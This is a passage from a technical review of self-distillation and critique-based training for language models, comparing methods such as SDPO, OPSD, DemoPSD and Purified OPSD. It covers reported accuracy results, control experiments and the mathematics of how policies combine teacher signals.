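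Next, Kim and colleagues fine-tuned the model on 800 correct answers that it had written while it could see full solutions. Its accuracy fell from 54.8 to 20.2 percent on AIME24 and from 92.2 to 65.5 percent on MATH500. Fine-tuning on 800 correct answers written without help lowered the scores only to 51.0 and 90.9 percent. Wrong answers can't explain the drop, because all the training answers were correct. But the answers written with solutions were only a sixth as long, so this comparison doesn't separate the effect of removing doubt from that of shortening the reasoning.

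Self-distillation on the model's own answers had a similar effect. The researchers trained several models with SDPO and GRPO on DAPO, which contains about 14,000 different problems, and gave SDPO's self-teacher correct solutions. GRPO raised the DeepSeek model's accuracy on AIME24 from 54.7 to 56.0 percent. SDPO with full solutions lowered accuracy by about 40 percent on AIME24 and about 15 percent on AMC23, another competition test. Giving the self-teacher only the write-ups reduced the drop, but the model still ended below its starting accuracy.

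Kim and colleagues report that the loss in thinking mode was 46 percent for Qwen3-1.7B and 12 percent for Qwen3-8B. With thinking mode off, Qwen3-8B expressed much less doubt before training. SDPO then lowered its AIME24 accuracy only from 25 to 23 percent and raised its AMC23 accuracy from 67 to 73 percent, though GRPO improved it far more.

The self-teacher's scores suggest why doubt disappears. Robert and Qader describe an analysis by Shen and colleagues that treats each score as pointwise mutual information, a measure of how strongly a token is associated with the privileged text. By Bayes' rule, the score can be rewritten as

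$$A_t=\log\frac{p(c\mid x,y_{\le t})}{p(c\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

A token gets a positive score if its presence makes it more likely that the privileged text was in the prompt. Someone who already has the solution has little reason to write "wait", so that word gets a negative score even when it would have led the policy to notice a mistake. Kim and colleagues measured an average divergence between the policy and self-teacher of 0.076 on common tokens and up to 6.8 times that on "Hmm".

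One of their examples shows what the policy can lose. The problem is to count the ways to fill a grid of two rows and three columns with digits so that the rows, read as numbers, add up to 999 and the columns, read the same way, add up to 99. Each column's two digits must add up to 9, and the top row's digits must add up to 8, which leaves 45 possibilities. The SDPO-trained model derived both conditions but left out the second when it counted, and it answered 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000. It checked the example given in the problem, but that example satisfies both conditions, so the check couldn't reveal the mistake. The GRPO-trained model checked several more cases and answered 45.

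To test whether losing the doubt words causes the harm, Kim and colleagues trained the DeepSeek model with GRPO and penalized those words directly. Whenever the model wrote one, they replaced its advantage with

$$\tilde A_t=\min(A_t,\,-0.5)$$

so the word became less probable even in correct answers. The model's answers became shorter and less accurate, though the decline was smaller than with SDPO. This is good evidence that suppressing doubt can reduce accuracy, but it doesn't show how much of SDPO's loss comes from that. The penalty also applies when "likely" or "check" has nothing to do with doubt.

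Asking the self-teacher to express more uncertainty helped only a little. When the DeepSeek model had a full solution in its prompt, this instruction raised its count of doubt words from 8.8 to 31.4 per answer, still far below the 182.5 it wrote without help. Training with SDPO and this instruction still made the model much less accurate.

### When brevity helps

These results seem to conflict with SDPO's success in chemistry, where shorter answers came with higher accuracy. Kim and colleagues attribute the difference to the range of problems. The chemistry questions fall into six main types, which appear in both training and testing. A policy can learn a direct procedure for each type and apply it without rechecking it.

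They tested this idea by training Qwen3-8B, with thinking mode off, on between 1 and 512 mathematics problems. With up to 128 problems, SDPO quickly reached high scores on the training problems while shortening answers to as little as an eighth of their original length. With 512 problems, its training score fell behind GRPO's. Despite its high scores on the training problems, SDPO lowered scores on AIME24 and MATH500. The drop was largest with the fewest training problems, and scores stayed below the untrained model's even with the full training set.

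It is less clear how far this applies to critiques. A self-teacher given an error message must still work out a repair, so it should still have reason for doubt. Kara and Ersoy's critiques supply the rest of the solution, which could suppress doubt just as a reference solution does. Kara and Ersoy didn't measure doubt or test their solver on other kinds of problem, so their results don't rule this out.

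### Is the answer the risky part?

Robert and Qader rank privileged information by risk, based on whether the student could work it out from what it sees at test time. The student can't do this with information that presupposes the answer, and may learn shortcuts that stop working when the information is gone. They call the ranking only partially supported and warn that it may contain errors.

The table gives their main evidence, with the riskiest information first.

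| Privileged information | Reported result | Kind of training |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer | 59.5 on C-Eval, against 63.0 with no privileged information | Larger model teaching a smaller one |
| Final answer | Little change | Self-distillation |
| Full solution | Up to 17% lower accuracy for thinking models | Self-distillation |
| First half of a solution | More than 20% fewer shortcuts when combined with the full solution | Self-distillation |
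| Step-by-step hints | 71.3 on C-Eval, against 63.0 with no privileged information | Larger model teaching a smaller one |
| Step-aligned critique | 5.3 points above full solutions | Self-distillation |
| Rubric, a list of criteria for a good answer | More varied answers, little gain in accuracy | Self-distillation |
| Interpreter feedback | 48.8% on LiveCodeBench, against 41.2% for GRPO | Self-distillation |

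The two results for the final answer do not support ranking it first. Much of the evidence on self-distillation comes from *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (Kaur, Ri and colleagues, 2026). Robert and Qader report that Kaur, Ri and colleagues found that the final answer alone kept a model close to its starting accuracy, while full solutions could do considerable harm. A full solution gives the model a path to the answer as well as the answer itself. This agrees with Kim and colleagues' finding that a model given only the write-up kept most of its doubt.

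The step-aligned critique is also a poor fit. Robert and Qader classify it as information that the student could reconstruct, but when an attempt is wrong, the critic's instructions require it to include the final answer. If presupposing the answer were the main danger, these critiques should have done about as badly as reference solutions. They did better, which suggests, if the result holds up on a larger test, that how much the text differs from the student's own reasoning also matters.

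The evidence for the safer end is weaker than it looks in the table. The C-Eval result for hints comes from a larger model teaching a smaller one, and the larger model can also pass on abilities that the smaller one lacks. The LiveCodeBench figure comes from combining interpreter reports with correct programs, and the reports alone did not beat GRPO. *Why Does Feedback-Augmented Self-Distillation Fail to Improve Retrieval-Interleaved Search Agents?* (Yang, Meng and Wen, 2026) examines a failure with agents that search for documents as they work, so feedback that isn't a solution can still fail to improve a model.

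The risk also depends on the learner and on how long its answers can be. Robert and Qader report that in Kaur and colleagues' experiments, the same information that harmed thinking models helped models trained to follow instructions. Full solutions gave the largest gains when answers had to be short, but the effect reversed as the length limit grew. We would expect this if solutions teach a model to reason briefly, since that helps only when a longer search isn't possible.

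Some methods therefore limit how much of the solution the teacher uses. AR-OPD (the table's fourth row) mixes the probabilities of a teacher given the whole solution, weighted 0.6, with those of a teacher given only the first half, weighted 0.4. ATESD gives the teacher more of the solution when the student stops improving and less when it learns quickly. Its reported gains are 1 to 2.3 points.

Complete lines of reasoning have done the most harm in self-distillation, especially to models that already reason at length. On this evidence, it is too simple to call presupposing the answer the main risk. Nobody has yet compared answers, solutions, hints and critiques in self-distillation with the same models and tests, so a developer can't assume that a critique is safe because it ranks below a solution.

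### Wrong and vague critiques

Kara and Ersoy's study provides little evidence about wrong critiques, because they gave the critic the reference solution and removed the problems it couldn't solve. Without that help, a critic that judges each step separately has to be very accurate. If it is right about 95 percent of steps and its errors are independent, it will misjudge at least one step in about 40 percent of ten-step solutions.

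Weaker critics have done worse in practice. When a model smaller than the learner wrote the critiques, Critique-GRPO did worse than GRPO. Li and colleagues didn't report how many of those critiques were wrong, so vagueness could also explain the result. Vague comments alone seriously hurt performance in Luo and colleagues' rerun of Critique Fine-Tuning, where the critique is the only training target.

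A wrong critique does more harm when no grader checks the result. Suppose every first answer to a prompt is correct, but a mistaken critique leads to a wrong revision. RLTF-SD gives that revision an advantage of 0 − 1 = −1, which makes it less likely. ILF with unit tests discards it. SDPO's loss contains no reward, so nothing in it counteracts the mistake. RLTF-SD and ILF lose most of their protection on essays or advice, where no reliable grader exists.

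Training can also make a model more sensitive to bad comments, as it did for Luo and colleagues' feedback-conditional policy. But the comments in that test described the quality of the answer the model was about to write, so the test doesn't measure how often a model accepts a false correction.

Developers can also train the critic to be more useful. RL4F, a method from 2023, used reinforcement learning to train a small critic for GPT-3, a model more than 200 times its size. GPT-3 revised its answers after reading the critiques, and the critic's reward depended on how good the revisions were. GPT-3's weights stayed fixed, so its answers improved only when the critic was available. The more recent VAC also selects critiques by the revisions they produce, but it trains the policy on those revisions so that it can later answer without the critic.

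Judging critiques by the revisions they produce encourages the critic to reveal the answer, which is often the surest way to get a correct revision. Developers can forbid this, as Li and colleagues did with MulFeRL's feedback provider, but even a critique that doesn't reveal the answer may help with only one problem. The text that best helps a model revise can also be bad for training. Full solutions helped Kim and colleagues' model most while it could see them, but training on the resulting answers greatly lowered its unaided accuracy. A better reward for a critic would be the policy's accuracy on other problems after learning from the critique, but measuring that would require a separate training run for each critique or batch of critiques.

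## Does the gain remain when critiques are withheld?

A policy that does well on new problems without critiques has not necessarily learned from critiques. It may have trained on similar problems or learned the same things from rewards. In self-distillation, it may also have copied a habit of the teacher's that did not come from the critiques.

### What a fair test compares

A fair test measures accuracy with and without critiques, both before and after training. All four scores are needed because the gap between aided and unaided accuracy can shrink either because unaided accuracy rises or because aided accuracy falls. Suppose a policy starts at 30 percent without critiques and 60 percent with them. If it scores 55 and 60 after training, it has probably learned much of the information the critiques provided. If it scores 30 and 35, it has only become worse at using critiques.

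The questions should include the training problems, new problems of the same kind and other tasks. For a policy trained on programming contests, these could be the contest problems it practised, some it has never seen, and a chemistry test. Three more training runs help to identify the cause of any gain:

| Run | What the policy learns from | What the run can rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Reward only | The same prompts, with scores but no critiques | A gain from practice and rewards |
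| Shuffled critiques | The same prompts, each with a critique of some other answer | A gain from having any extra text |
| Problem-only teacher | A teacher whose prompt contains no critique | A gain from other differences between teacher and student |

A shuffled critique may still give away the solution if it was written for another answer to the same problem, but not if it comes from a different problem. A teacher that sees only the problem is informative only if the teacher and student differ in something besides the critique. If they share weights, prompt and mode, their probabilities are identical and the student learns nothing. In OPSD they differ because only the teacher uses thinking mode.

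Robert and Qader also ask for equal computing budgets, a model from outside the Qwen family, and a comparison of older and newer benchmarks. The benchmark comparison checks for memorization, since some models can complete half of the AIME 2024 problem statements from memory. Comparing methods by training steps can hide differences in computing time. In one measurement they cite, with budgets equalized, an OPSD step on Qwen3-8B took 20.6 seconds and a GRPO step took 11.2.

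### Calculating the retained share

Let a₀ and a₁ be unaided accuracy before and after training, and let a_c be accuracy with critiques before training. The share of the critiques' help that the policy retains is

$$s=\frac{a_1-a_0}{a_c-a_0}$$

In an invented example, a model solves 30 percent of new problems alone and 60 percent with critiques. After training on critiques, it solves 48 percent alone. That is 18 of the 30 percentage points that critiques added, so s is 60 percent.

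A reward-only run with the same number of updates might reach 42 percent. By the same formula, it would count as retaining 40 percent of the help, although it never saw a critique. The critiques would then have added only six points to what rewards achieved, or 20 percent of the original help. If a run with shuffled critiques reached 46 percent, the content of the critiques would account for only two points. With more reward training, a₁ can exceed a_c, which puts s above 100 percent.

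The retained share is also inflated in real results. In Song and colleagues' experiments on MATH500, the Llama model scored 0.376 alone and 0.583 after a critique. RLTF-SD training on DAPO raised its unaided score to 0.548, a retained share of 83 percent. But GRPO without critiques reached 0.526, which gives a share of 72 percent, so the critiques account for only about 11 percentage points. The score of 0.583 also includes the benefit of a second attempt, so the formula overstates how much the critique helped.

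### An early test in a grid world

In *Is Feedback All You Need?*, McCallum, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2023) tested feedback given only during training, using agents much simpler than a language model. The agents act in BabyAI, a set of small grid worlds with instructions such as "pick up a blue key". Each agent is a three-layer transformer that learns to predict the next action from recorded episodes in which another agent moved at random. Its input can include an instruction or a desired reward, along with a comment at each step.

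A program writes the comments from templates, telling the agent when an action is impossible ("You can't move forward while you're facing the wall") or when it has completed part of its task. At test time, the agent either kept receiving comments or received a fixed random vector that carried no information.

The table shows the percentage of sub-goals the agent reaches, averaged over eight levels, in new environments similar to those used in training. The second column compares agents that received comments only during training with agents that never received any.

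| Agent's input | Comments in training only | Further change with comments at test time |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction and both kinds of comment | +4.3 | −7.2 |
| Instruction and objections | +5.6 | −10.0 |
| Instruction and progress reports | −1.3 | +4.2 |
| Desired reward and both kinds of comment | +2.6 | −1.2 |
| Desired reward and objections | +1.9 | −0.2 |
| Desired reward and progress reports | +3.8 | −3.6 |

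Comments during training were usually enough, and continuing them at test time usually hurt performance. McCallum and colleagues suspect that the comments an agent receives at test time differ too much from those in the training episodes. For example, an agent that moves at random presumably bumps into walls far more often than a trained one.

The exception was the agent trained with both instructions and progress reports. On a level where it had to walk to an object in a single room, it scored 13.3 points below the agent trained without comments. Supplying the reports at test time raised its score by 18.8 points, so it had apparently come to depend on them. McCallum and colleagues suggest that instructions and progress reports are hard to learn from together because both concern long sequences of actions.

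The study shows that training with text can improve a policy that later acts without it. It provides weaker evidence about why, because it included no agent trained on shuffled comments. Templates about walls and doors also differ greatly from critiques of programs or proofs.

### SDPO on problems it had not practised

The original SDPO study trained and tested on the same LiveCodeBench problems, holding back only some of each problem's unit tests. In *Does Self-Distillation Improve Reasoning?*, Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues (2026) split the problems into equal training and test sets. They trained three models with SDPO and GRPO for 200 steps and repeated each run with four random seeds. The figures are changes in accuracy, in percentage points.

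| Model | SDPO, practised problems, same tests | SDPO, practised problems, new tests | SDPO, new problems | GRPO, new problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +23.1 | +18.4 | −2.5 | +3.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | +22.5 | +17.2 | −0.5 | +4.9 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | +18.3 | +16.7 | −9.9 | +2.6 |

Between 76 and 91 percent of SDPO's gain carried over to unseen unit tests, but none carried over to new problems. Adhinarta and colleagues point out that all the tests for a problem check the same specification, so a program that passes some of them will usually pass the rest. Held-out tests therefore hardly measure whether the policy has become better at programming.

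The original result was reproduced on the training problems. After 80 steps, Qwen3-8B scored 48.6 percent with SDPO and 43.8 percent with GRPO on the tests used in training. On new problems, SDPO was already behind, with 30.1 percent against 33.3 percent. After about 160 steps, GRPO also overtook SDPO on the training problems with both Qwen models, though not with Olmo.

The test set contains only about 65 problems, so SDPO's changes of −0.5 and −2.5 points could easily be noise. The differences between the methods are more convincing. GRPO trained on the same small set of problems, and its change was better than SDPO's by 6.2, 5.4 and 12.5 points on the three models.

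Adhinarta and colleagues also found that Qwen3-14B wrote less varied programs after SDPO than after GRPO. They compared the structure of eight programs per training problem, ignoring superficial differences, and take the lower variety as a sign of memorization. Robert and Qader report a related result by Nicolicioiu and colleagues. Self-distillation raised Qwen3-8B's single-attempt accuracy from 71.9 to 73.4 percent, but the chance that at least one of 16 attempts was correct fell from 83.6 to 78.5 percent, so the model had lost some of its rarer correct solutions.

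This is strong evidence against SDPO's reported advantage in programming, but it doesn't isolate the effect of critiques. The self-teacher's prompt could contain a successful program as well as error messages, and the program may have led the policy to memorize one solution.

### Performance on other subjects

Adhinarta and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B separately on each of the four science subjects and on tool use, then tested every trained model on all five tasks. As in the original experiments on these tasks, they gave the self-teacher correct answers instead of critiques. The table gives accuracy on the training task and the average change on the other four, in percentage points.

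| Training subject | SDPO, same subject | GRPO, same subject | SDPO, other subjects | GRPO, other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 52.5% | 51.0% | −12.8 | +1.2 |
| Chemistry | 77.7% | 68.9% | −16.6 | +1.6 |
| Materials science | 73.5% | 76.2% | −7.1 | +1.2 |
| Physics | 73.1% | 72.4% | −12.5 | +0.9 |
| Tool use | 53.5% | 66.3% | +0.9 | −2.1 |

On the training subject, the two methods averaged 66.1 and 67.0 percent, up from 49.6 percent before training. The two earlier comparisons, by contrast, both favoured SDPO. Some of the disagreement may come from when training was stopped, because SDPO learns faster at first and Hübotter and colleagues reported the highest accuracy reached within five hours. But that cannot explain the six-point lead for SDPO that Liu and colleagues found after 200 steps.

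The losses on other subjects are much larger than the usual variation between seeds. After training on chemistry, the SDPO model's accuracy in materials science fell from 59.0 to 36.0 percent. The questions have four options, so random guessing would score 25 percent.

Hübotter and colleagues had found much smaller drops in scores on other tests after training on programming, and Robert and Qader note that SDPO did less harm than GRPO in those tests. Neither result settles what happens with critiques, because neither experiment used critiques alone.

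### The direction of the updates

A self-teacher would be ideal if it gave every answer the probability

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi(y\mid x)\,\exp\big(R(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

Moving the policy towards this teacher would be the same as reinforcement learning. The logarithm of π/π* is a constant minus R/β, and the constant has no effect on the average gradient. The update is therefore

$$-\nabla\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\mathrm{sg}[\pi^*]\big)=\frac{1}{\beta}\,\nabla\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[R(x,y)\big]$$

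Adhinarta and colleagues prove that the direction is also the same with the teacher first, provided that rewards are 0 or 1.

To find out how close real self-teachers come to this ideal, they computed the direction g of each method's first update and compared it with the gradient of the expected reward on new problems, J_new. For a small step η,

$$J_{\text{new}}(\theta+\eta g)-J_{\text{new}}(\theta)\;\approx\;\eta\;\nabla J_{\text{new}}(\theta)\cdot g$$

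The cosine of the angle between the two directions shows whether such a step should help. It is 1 if the directions are the same, 0 if they are perpendicular, and negative if the step would lower the reward.

On LiveCodeBench with Qwen3-8B, the cosine was 0.121 for GRPO and −0.167 for SDPO. With Qwen3-14B, SDPO's cosine was 0.013, too close to zero to interpret. On mathematics, all 24 versions of OPSD tested with Qwen models had negative cosines. GRPO's updates varied a great deal between seeds. SDPO and OPSD gave almost the same update with every seed, so self-distillation provided the steady signal its developers had hoped for, but in the wrong direction.

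The measurement applies only to a very small first step and poorly predicts the outcome of a whole run. With Olmo, SDPO's cosine was slightly positive (0.062), yet accuracy on new problems fell by 9.9 points. Some OPSD versions with negative cosines produced large gains. The cosines show that these self-teachers are far from ideal, but the accuracy results are better evidence of the harm.

Averaging over all tokens may also hide some useful ones. Robert and Qader describe a study by Armandpour and colleagues, who found that distillation helps mainly on wrong answers. They estimate that the signal would be ten to fifteen times better if training used only the tokens where the teacher pushes towards success, which are about half of the total. Finding those tokens requires knowing how each answer turns out, and no method has yet achieved this gain in practice.

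### OPSD without the solution

OPSD's self-teacher thinks at length while the student answers directly, so the gains may come from this difference rather than from the solution in the teacher's prompt. Adhinarta and colleagues kept the difference and changed only the solution. The table gives the students' accuracy with thinking mode off, averaged over three mathematics competitions, at the best checkpoint of each training run.

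| Training | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.1% | 18.0% | 19.3% | 21.8% |
| OPSD, correct solution | 19.5% | 45.8% | 33.1% | 50.8% |
| OPSD, solution to another problem | 22.1% | 46.1% | 33.2% | 52.1% |
| OPSD, problem only | 12.3% | 34.4% | 44.6% | 55.7% |
| Fine-tuning on the solutions | 27.9% | 48.5% | 50.0% | 51.4% |

The correct solution was never the best choice for OPSD, and a solution to another problem worked just as well. With the two smaller models, the problem-only teacher did clearly worse, so extra text in the prompt helped, even though it didn't have to be about the problem. The table therefore shows why a test needs both the problem-only control and the control with a solution to another problem.

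When the teacher's thinking mode was off as well, the gains nearly disappeared, and Qwen3-8B reached only 19.5 percent with the correct solution. Students whose teachers used thinking mode learned to think even with their own thinking mode off. Their answers were about three to six times as long as before training, and many contained long reasoning, followed by the marker that ends a block of thinking and then a tidy solution.

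Zhao and colleagues tested their students with thinking mode on, and the best version of OPSD gained 7.4, 0.8, 2.2 and 1.1 points on the four models. Most of these gains remained when the teacher had thinking mode off.

The same doubt applies to the lead over GRPO that Kara and Ersoy reported for step-aligned critiques, but not to the critiques' smaller lead over reference solutions. The doubt applies less to SDPO, because its self-teacher normally differs from the policy only in its prompt and how recent its weights are.

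### Where the information gets lost

A solution could fail to help because the self-teacher doesn't understand it, because the teacher's scores don't reflect it, or because the student doesn't learn from the scores. In *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance*, Qiu and Agarwal (2026) checked these possibilities one at a time, using three Qwen3 models and mathematics problems with worked solutions.

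The teacher understood the solutions. In the first test, the teacher tried problems that the same model had failed 12 times. In the second, it continued an answer that contained a mistake, and the continuation counted as correct only if it fixed or abandoned the mistake and reached a valid solution.

| Teacher's prompt | Test | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problem only | Hard problems | 2.9% | 1.1% | 0.0% |
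| Solution to another problem | Hard problems | 1.1% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| Correct solution | Hard problems | 40.5% | 64.2% | 58.6% |
| Problem only | Continuing after a mistake | 48.5% | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Solution to another problem | Continuing after a mistake | 41.5% | 51.0% | 53.5% |
| Correct solution | Continuing after a mistake | 74.5% | 88.5% | 88.5% |

Some of this improvement came from copying. On the hard problems, a third of the improved answers closely reproduced the solution, and fewer than half were self-contained derivations.

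The teacher was much worse at recognizing mistakes. For each model, Qiu and Agarwal showed the teacher 200 pairs of partial answers, one correct so far and one containing an error. Even with the solution in its prompt, the teacher identified only 13.0 to 25.5 percent of the faulty answers, and it judged both answers correctly in at most 13 percent of pairs. Replies that they could not parse counted as wrong, which lowers these figures somewhat. Evidently, a teacher can finish a problem correctly by following the solution without noticing where the student went wrong.

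OPSD, however, uses the teacher's token probabilities rather than its verdict, and these might still reveal mistakes. Qiu and Agarwal tested whether the teacher disagreed more with wrong answers than with correct ones. In most settings, its disagreement distinguished the two barely better than chance.

They also cut answers off shortly before a known mistake and had the student write four continuations of each. Choosing the continuation that the informed teacher favoured most, relative to the student, raised the success rate from 57.4 to 63.1 percent with the smallest model. With the two larger models, it made no reliable difference.

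This weakness may matter less for critiques. A good critique shows where the mistake is, whereas the teacher in this audit had to find it by comparing the answer with a solution. In Kara and Ersoy's plots, critiques lowered the scores mainly around the mistake, which suggests that showing the teacher its location can help, although the audit doesn't test this.

### What the students learned from the solutions

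Qiu and Agarwal found that a teacher given only the problem usually worked better than one with the solution when the teacher was thinking and the student answered directly. After 100 updates, students of the problem-only teacher scored 1.4, 15.2 and 8.6 points higher on the three models, although the first difference is too uncertain to count as a lead. The result for Qwen3-4B conflicts with that of Adhinarta and colleagues, whose problem-only teacher did 11 points worse on that model. The latter study used different tests and reported the best checkpoint instead of a fixed step, which may explain some of the difference. In both studies, students could make large gains without the correct solution.

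Qiu and Agarwal also trained repeatedly on problems that the model had failed in all 12 attempts. With thinking mode off, the chance that at least one of eight answers was correct rose by 25 to 48 percentage points. The model could probably have solved some of these problems before training if given more attempts. On a stricter set, where two judges had confirmed 16 failures on each problem, the trained models answered correctly only 3 to 7 percent of the time. The sets had only 11 to 60 problems per model, so even 16 passes through them produced few updates.

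The last part of the audit comes closest to training on critiques. GPT-5.6-Sol marked the error in a wrong answer and wrote an instruction for repairing it. The teacher then continued the answer from the error, with the instruction and the worked solution in its prompt. Qiu and Agarwal kept the correct continuations and fine-tuned the student on them in place of some or all of its OPSD updates.

The student did learn to predict such corrections, assigning higher probability to corrections for new problems. But when it had to continue from an error by itself, it did worse than a student trained with ordinary OPSD. When corrections replaced all OPSD updates, accuracy on five competition tests also fell below that of the untrained models, by 7.3 points with Qwen3-4B and 2.4 points with Qwen3-8B.

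This pilot tested the two models on only 25 and 20 problems, and the untrained models already solved 86 to 92 percent of them, which left little room for improvement. The result is therefore only a mild warning about methods that fine-tune on corrected answers. ILF also trains on a complete answer to the original prompt, whereas the students in this pilot learned to write what comes after a mistake.

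### How much of the evidence for critiques survives

These studies do little to weaken the strongest results for RLTF-SD. Its large lead over GRPO on Knights and Knaves came from an experiment that used new problems and included a reward-only run, two requirements of a fair test. Neither Adhinarta and colleagues nor Qiu and Agarwal tested a reward-weighted objective like RLTF-SD's.

RLTF-SD still needs a control closer to the problem-only teacher, in which the policy revises its answer without a critique and then trains on that revision in the same way. If this worked nearly as well, most of the gain would come from extra attempts. Song and colleagues tested whether the content of critiques matters by comparing them with one-sentence verdicts. Using critiques from other puzzles would be a stricter test because it would keep the length and style the same.

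The puzzles are also a narrow test, because new ones closely resemble those used in training. In mathematics, RLTF-SD's gains were small. There is therefore good evidence that training on critiques improves accuracy without them on tasks that one procedure can solve, but only weak evidence that it does so on varied reasoning problems.

The evidence for self-distillation is poor. Interpreter reports alone raised SDPO's accuracy on programming problems used in training, but combining reports with correct programs brought no gain on new problems in Adhinarta and colleagues' experiment. Reports alone might generalize better because they don't show the self-teacher a solution to memorize, but the published comparisons don't settle whether they do.

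### DemoPSD

Several groups have tried to repair self-distillation by changing how closely the student follows the teacher. Li, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *DemoPSD*, assume that a large disagreement between the two is a sign that the teacher is relying on information the student won't have. Their method replaces the teacher's probabilities q with a mixture that includes the student's own probabilities π:

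$$q_{\text{mix}}\;\propto\;q^{\,1-\alpha}\,\pi^{\,\alpha},\qquad \alpha=2\,\alpha_{\max}\big(\sigma(\beta d)-\tfrac12\big)$$

Here d is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between q and π at that token, σ is the logistic function, and β controls how quickly α rises. The student trains towards the mixture, which multiplies the teacher's influence on the gradient by 1 − α.

DemoPSD always gives the teacher at least 85 percent of the weight, because α_max is 0.15. Robert and Qader therefore overstate the change when they describe DemoPSD as ignoring the teacher when it and the policy disagree too much. In the example with "Don't include n", the policy gave the closing bracket a probability of 0.4 and the self-teacher gave it 0.9. With β at 50, α is almost exactly 0.15 and the target becomes 0.86.

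Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on the four science subjects, with correct answers as the privileged information.

| Test | GRPO | SDPO | DemoPSD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy, science questions | 60.5% | 63.4% | 65.1% |
| At least one of 16 answers correct | 75.4% | 79.3% | 82.1% |
| GPQA, harder science questions not used in training | – | 46.5% | 54.4% |

On GPQA, the SDPO model trained on chemistry fell from 40.5 to 28.6 percent during training, while DemoPSD ended at 41.8 percent. DemoPSD seems to prevent much of the damage that Adhinarta and colleagues found when they tested SDPO on other subjects. But GPQA questions come from the same three sciences, so they are a milder test than a change of subject.

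The comparison also favours DemoPSD in that Li and colleagues chose β separately for each subject and reported the best scores from the two or three values they tried. In biology, one of the two values gave no improvement over SDPO.

DemoPSD does not include the full set of controls. Its GPQA comparison omits GRPO, which preserved accuracy on other subjects in Adhinarta and colleagues' runs. Comparing DemoPSD with its two baselines, GRPO and SDPO, also cannot test whether the correct answer in the teacher's prompt has to belong to the same question.

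Li and colleagues prove that their method reduces leakage of privileged information, but they define leakage by the size of the difference between the teacher's and the student's log-probabilities. Giving the teacher less weight reduces this quantity whether the difference reflects a shortcut or a useful correction. This matters for critiques because a critique of an unfamiliar mistake is supposed to make the teacher disagree with the student.

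### Purified OPSD

Purified OPSD, by Shen and colleagues, tries to identify the shortcuts directly. As Robert and Qader explain, it gives one copy of the model the answer but not the problem. This copy's predictions cannot come from working on the problem, so the method removes what they contribute to the teacher's signal. It also keeps the target close to what the initial model would write from the problem alone.

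Qiu and Agarwal tested this method with thinking mode on for both teacher and student. A teacher that sees only the problem is then identical to the student at the start and produces no update, so any improvement has to begin with the teacher seeing the solution. After 100 updates, the three Qwen models scored 0.7 to 1.9 points above their starting accuracy with Purified OPSD, and 1.9 to 3.6 points below it with ordinary OPSD. OLMo-3-7B-Think's accuracy rose from 55.8 to 58.5 percent with Purified OPSD and fell to 52.4 percent with ordinary OPSD.

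The gains are small, but they are the clearest evidence in either study that a student can benefit from privileged information it no longer has. They appeared on competition problems outside the training set and in two model families. In a separate programming test with Qwen3-4B, Purified OPSD scored 4.5 points higher than ordinary OPSD on LiveCodeBench and 6.6 points higher on new problems from another collection of contests.

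The method passes the problem-only control, but this result alone doesn't prove that the solution has to match the problem, because a solution to another problem would also produce updates. The result is also about solutions, whereas a critique often contains no answer that a model could copy. The same set-up could be used to test critiques directly, with teacher and student in the same mode and critiques in place of solutions. A second run would then use critiques written for other problems.

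## What one policy loses when it absorbs many critiques

Critiques that match their problems can still conflict. Two readers may object to the same answer for opposite reasons. At test time, the policy gets the prompt without either critique and has only one distribution over answers. Training therefore has to combine the critiques, and the loss determines how it combines them.

### Two kinds of average

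Suppose prompt x receives critique c with probability p(c | x), and let q_c(y) be the probability that the self-teacher assigns to answer y when c is in its prompt. Assume for now that the critique doesn't depend on the answer the policy wrote. This is true of a worked solution or a reader's standing preference, but not of most critiques.

OPSD puts the teacher first in the divergence. The average of that loss over critiques splits into two parts:

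$$\mathbb{E}_c\,\mathrm{KL}(q_c\,\|\,\pi)=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_c\,\mathrm{KL}(q_c\,\|\,\bar q)}_{I(y;\,c\,\mid\,x)}+\mathrm{KL}(\bar q\,\|\,\pi),\qquad \bar q(y)=\sum_c p(c\mid x)\,q_c(y)$$

The split comes from writing log(q_c/π) as log(q_c/q̄) + log(q̄/π) and averaging each piece. Only KL(q̄ ‖ π) depends on the policy, and it is zero when π equals q̄, so the best policy is the arithmetic mixture of the teachers, which gives each answer its average probability. The remaining error, I(y; c | x), is the mutual information between answer and critique given the prompt. It measures how much the critique helps to predict the teacher's answer, and a policy that doesn't see the critique can't reduce it. *Self-Distilled RLVR* (Yang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) proves the same result for single tokens.

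SDPO's programming runs put the student first, which leads to a different optimum:

$$\mathbb{E}_c\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,q_c)=\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,g)-\log Z,\qquad g(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\exp\Big(\sum_c p(c\mid x)\log q_c(y)\Big)$$

The best policy is now g, the teachers' normalized geometric mean. It averages the logarithms of the probabilities, and Z rescales the results to sum to one.

In an invented example, users ask what a mortgage is. Half always want a one-sentence answer (A), half always want a full page (B), and a paragraph (C) is the compromise.

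| | A: sentence | B: page | C: paragraph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher told to be brief | 0.80 | 0.01 | 0.19 |
| Teacher told to be thorough | 0.01 | 0.80 | 0.19 |
| Arithmetic mixture | 0.405 | 0.405 | 0.19 |
| Normalized geometric mean | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.52 |

Each teacher's divergence from the mixture is 0.80 ln(0.80/0.405) + 0.01 ln(0.01/0.405), or about 0.51 nats (units of information based on the natural logarithm), and this is the error left over. For the geometric mean, A and B each get √(0.80 × 0.01) = 0.089 and C gets 0.19. Dividing these three values by their sum, 0.37, gives the last row.

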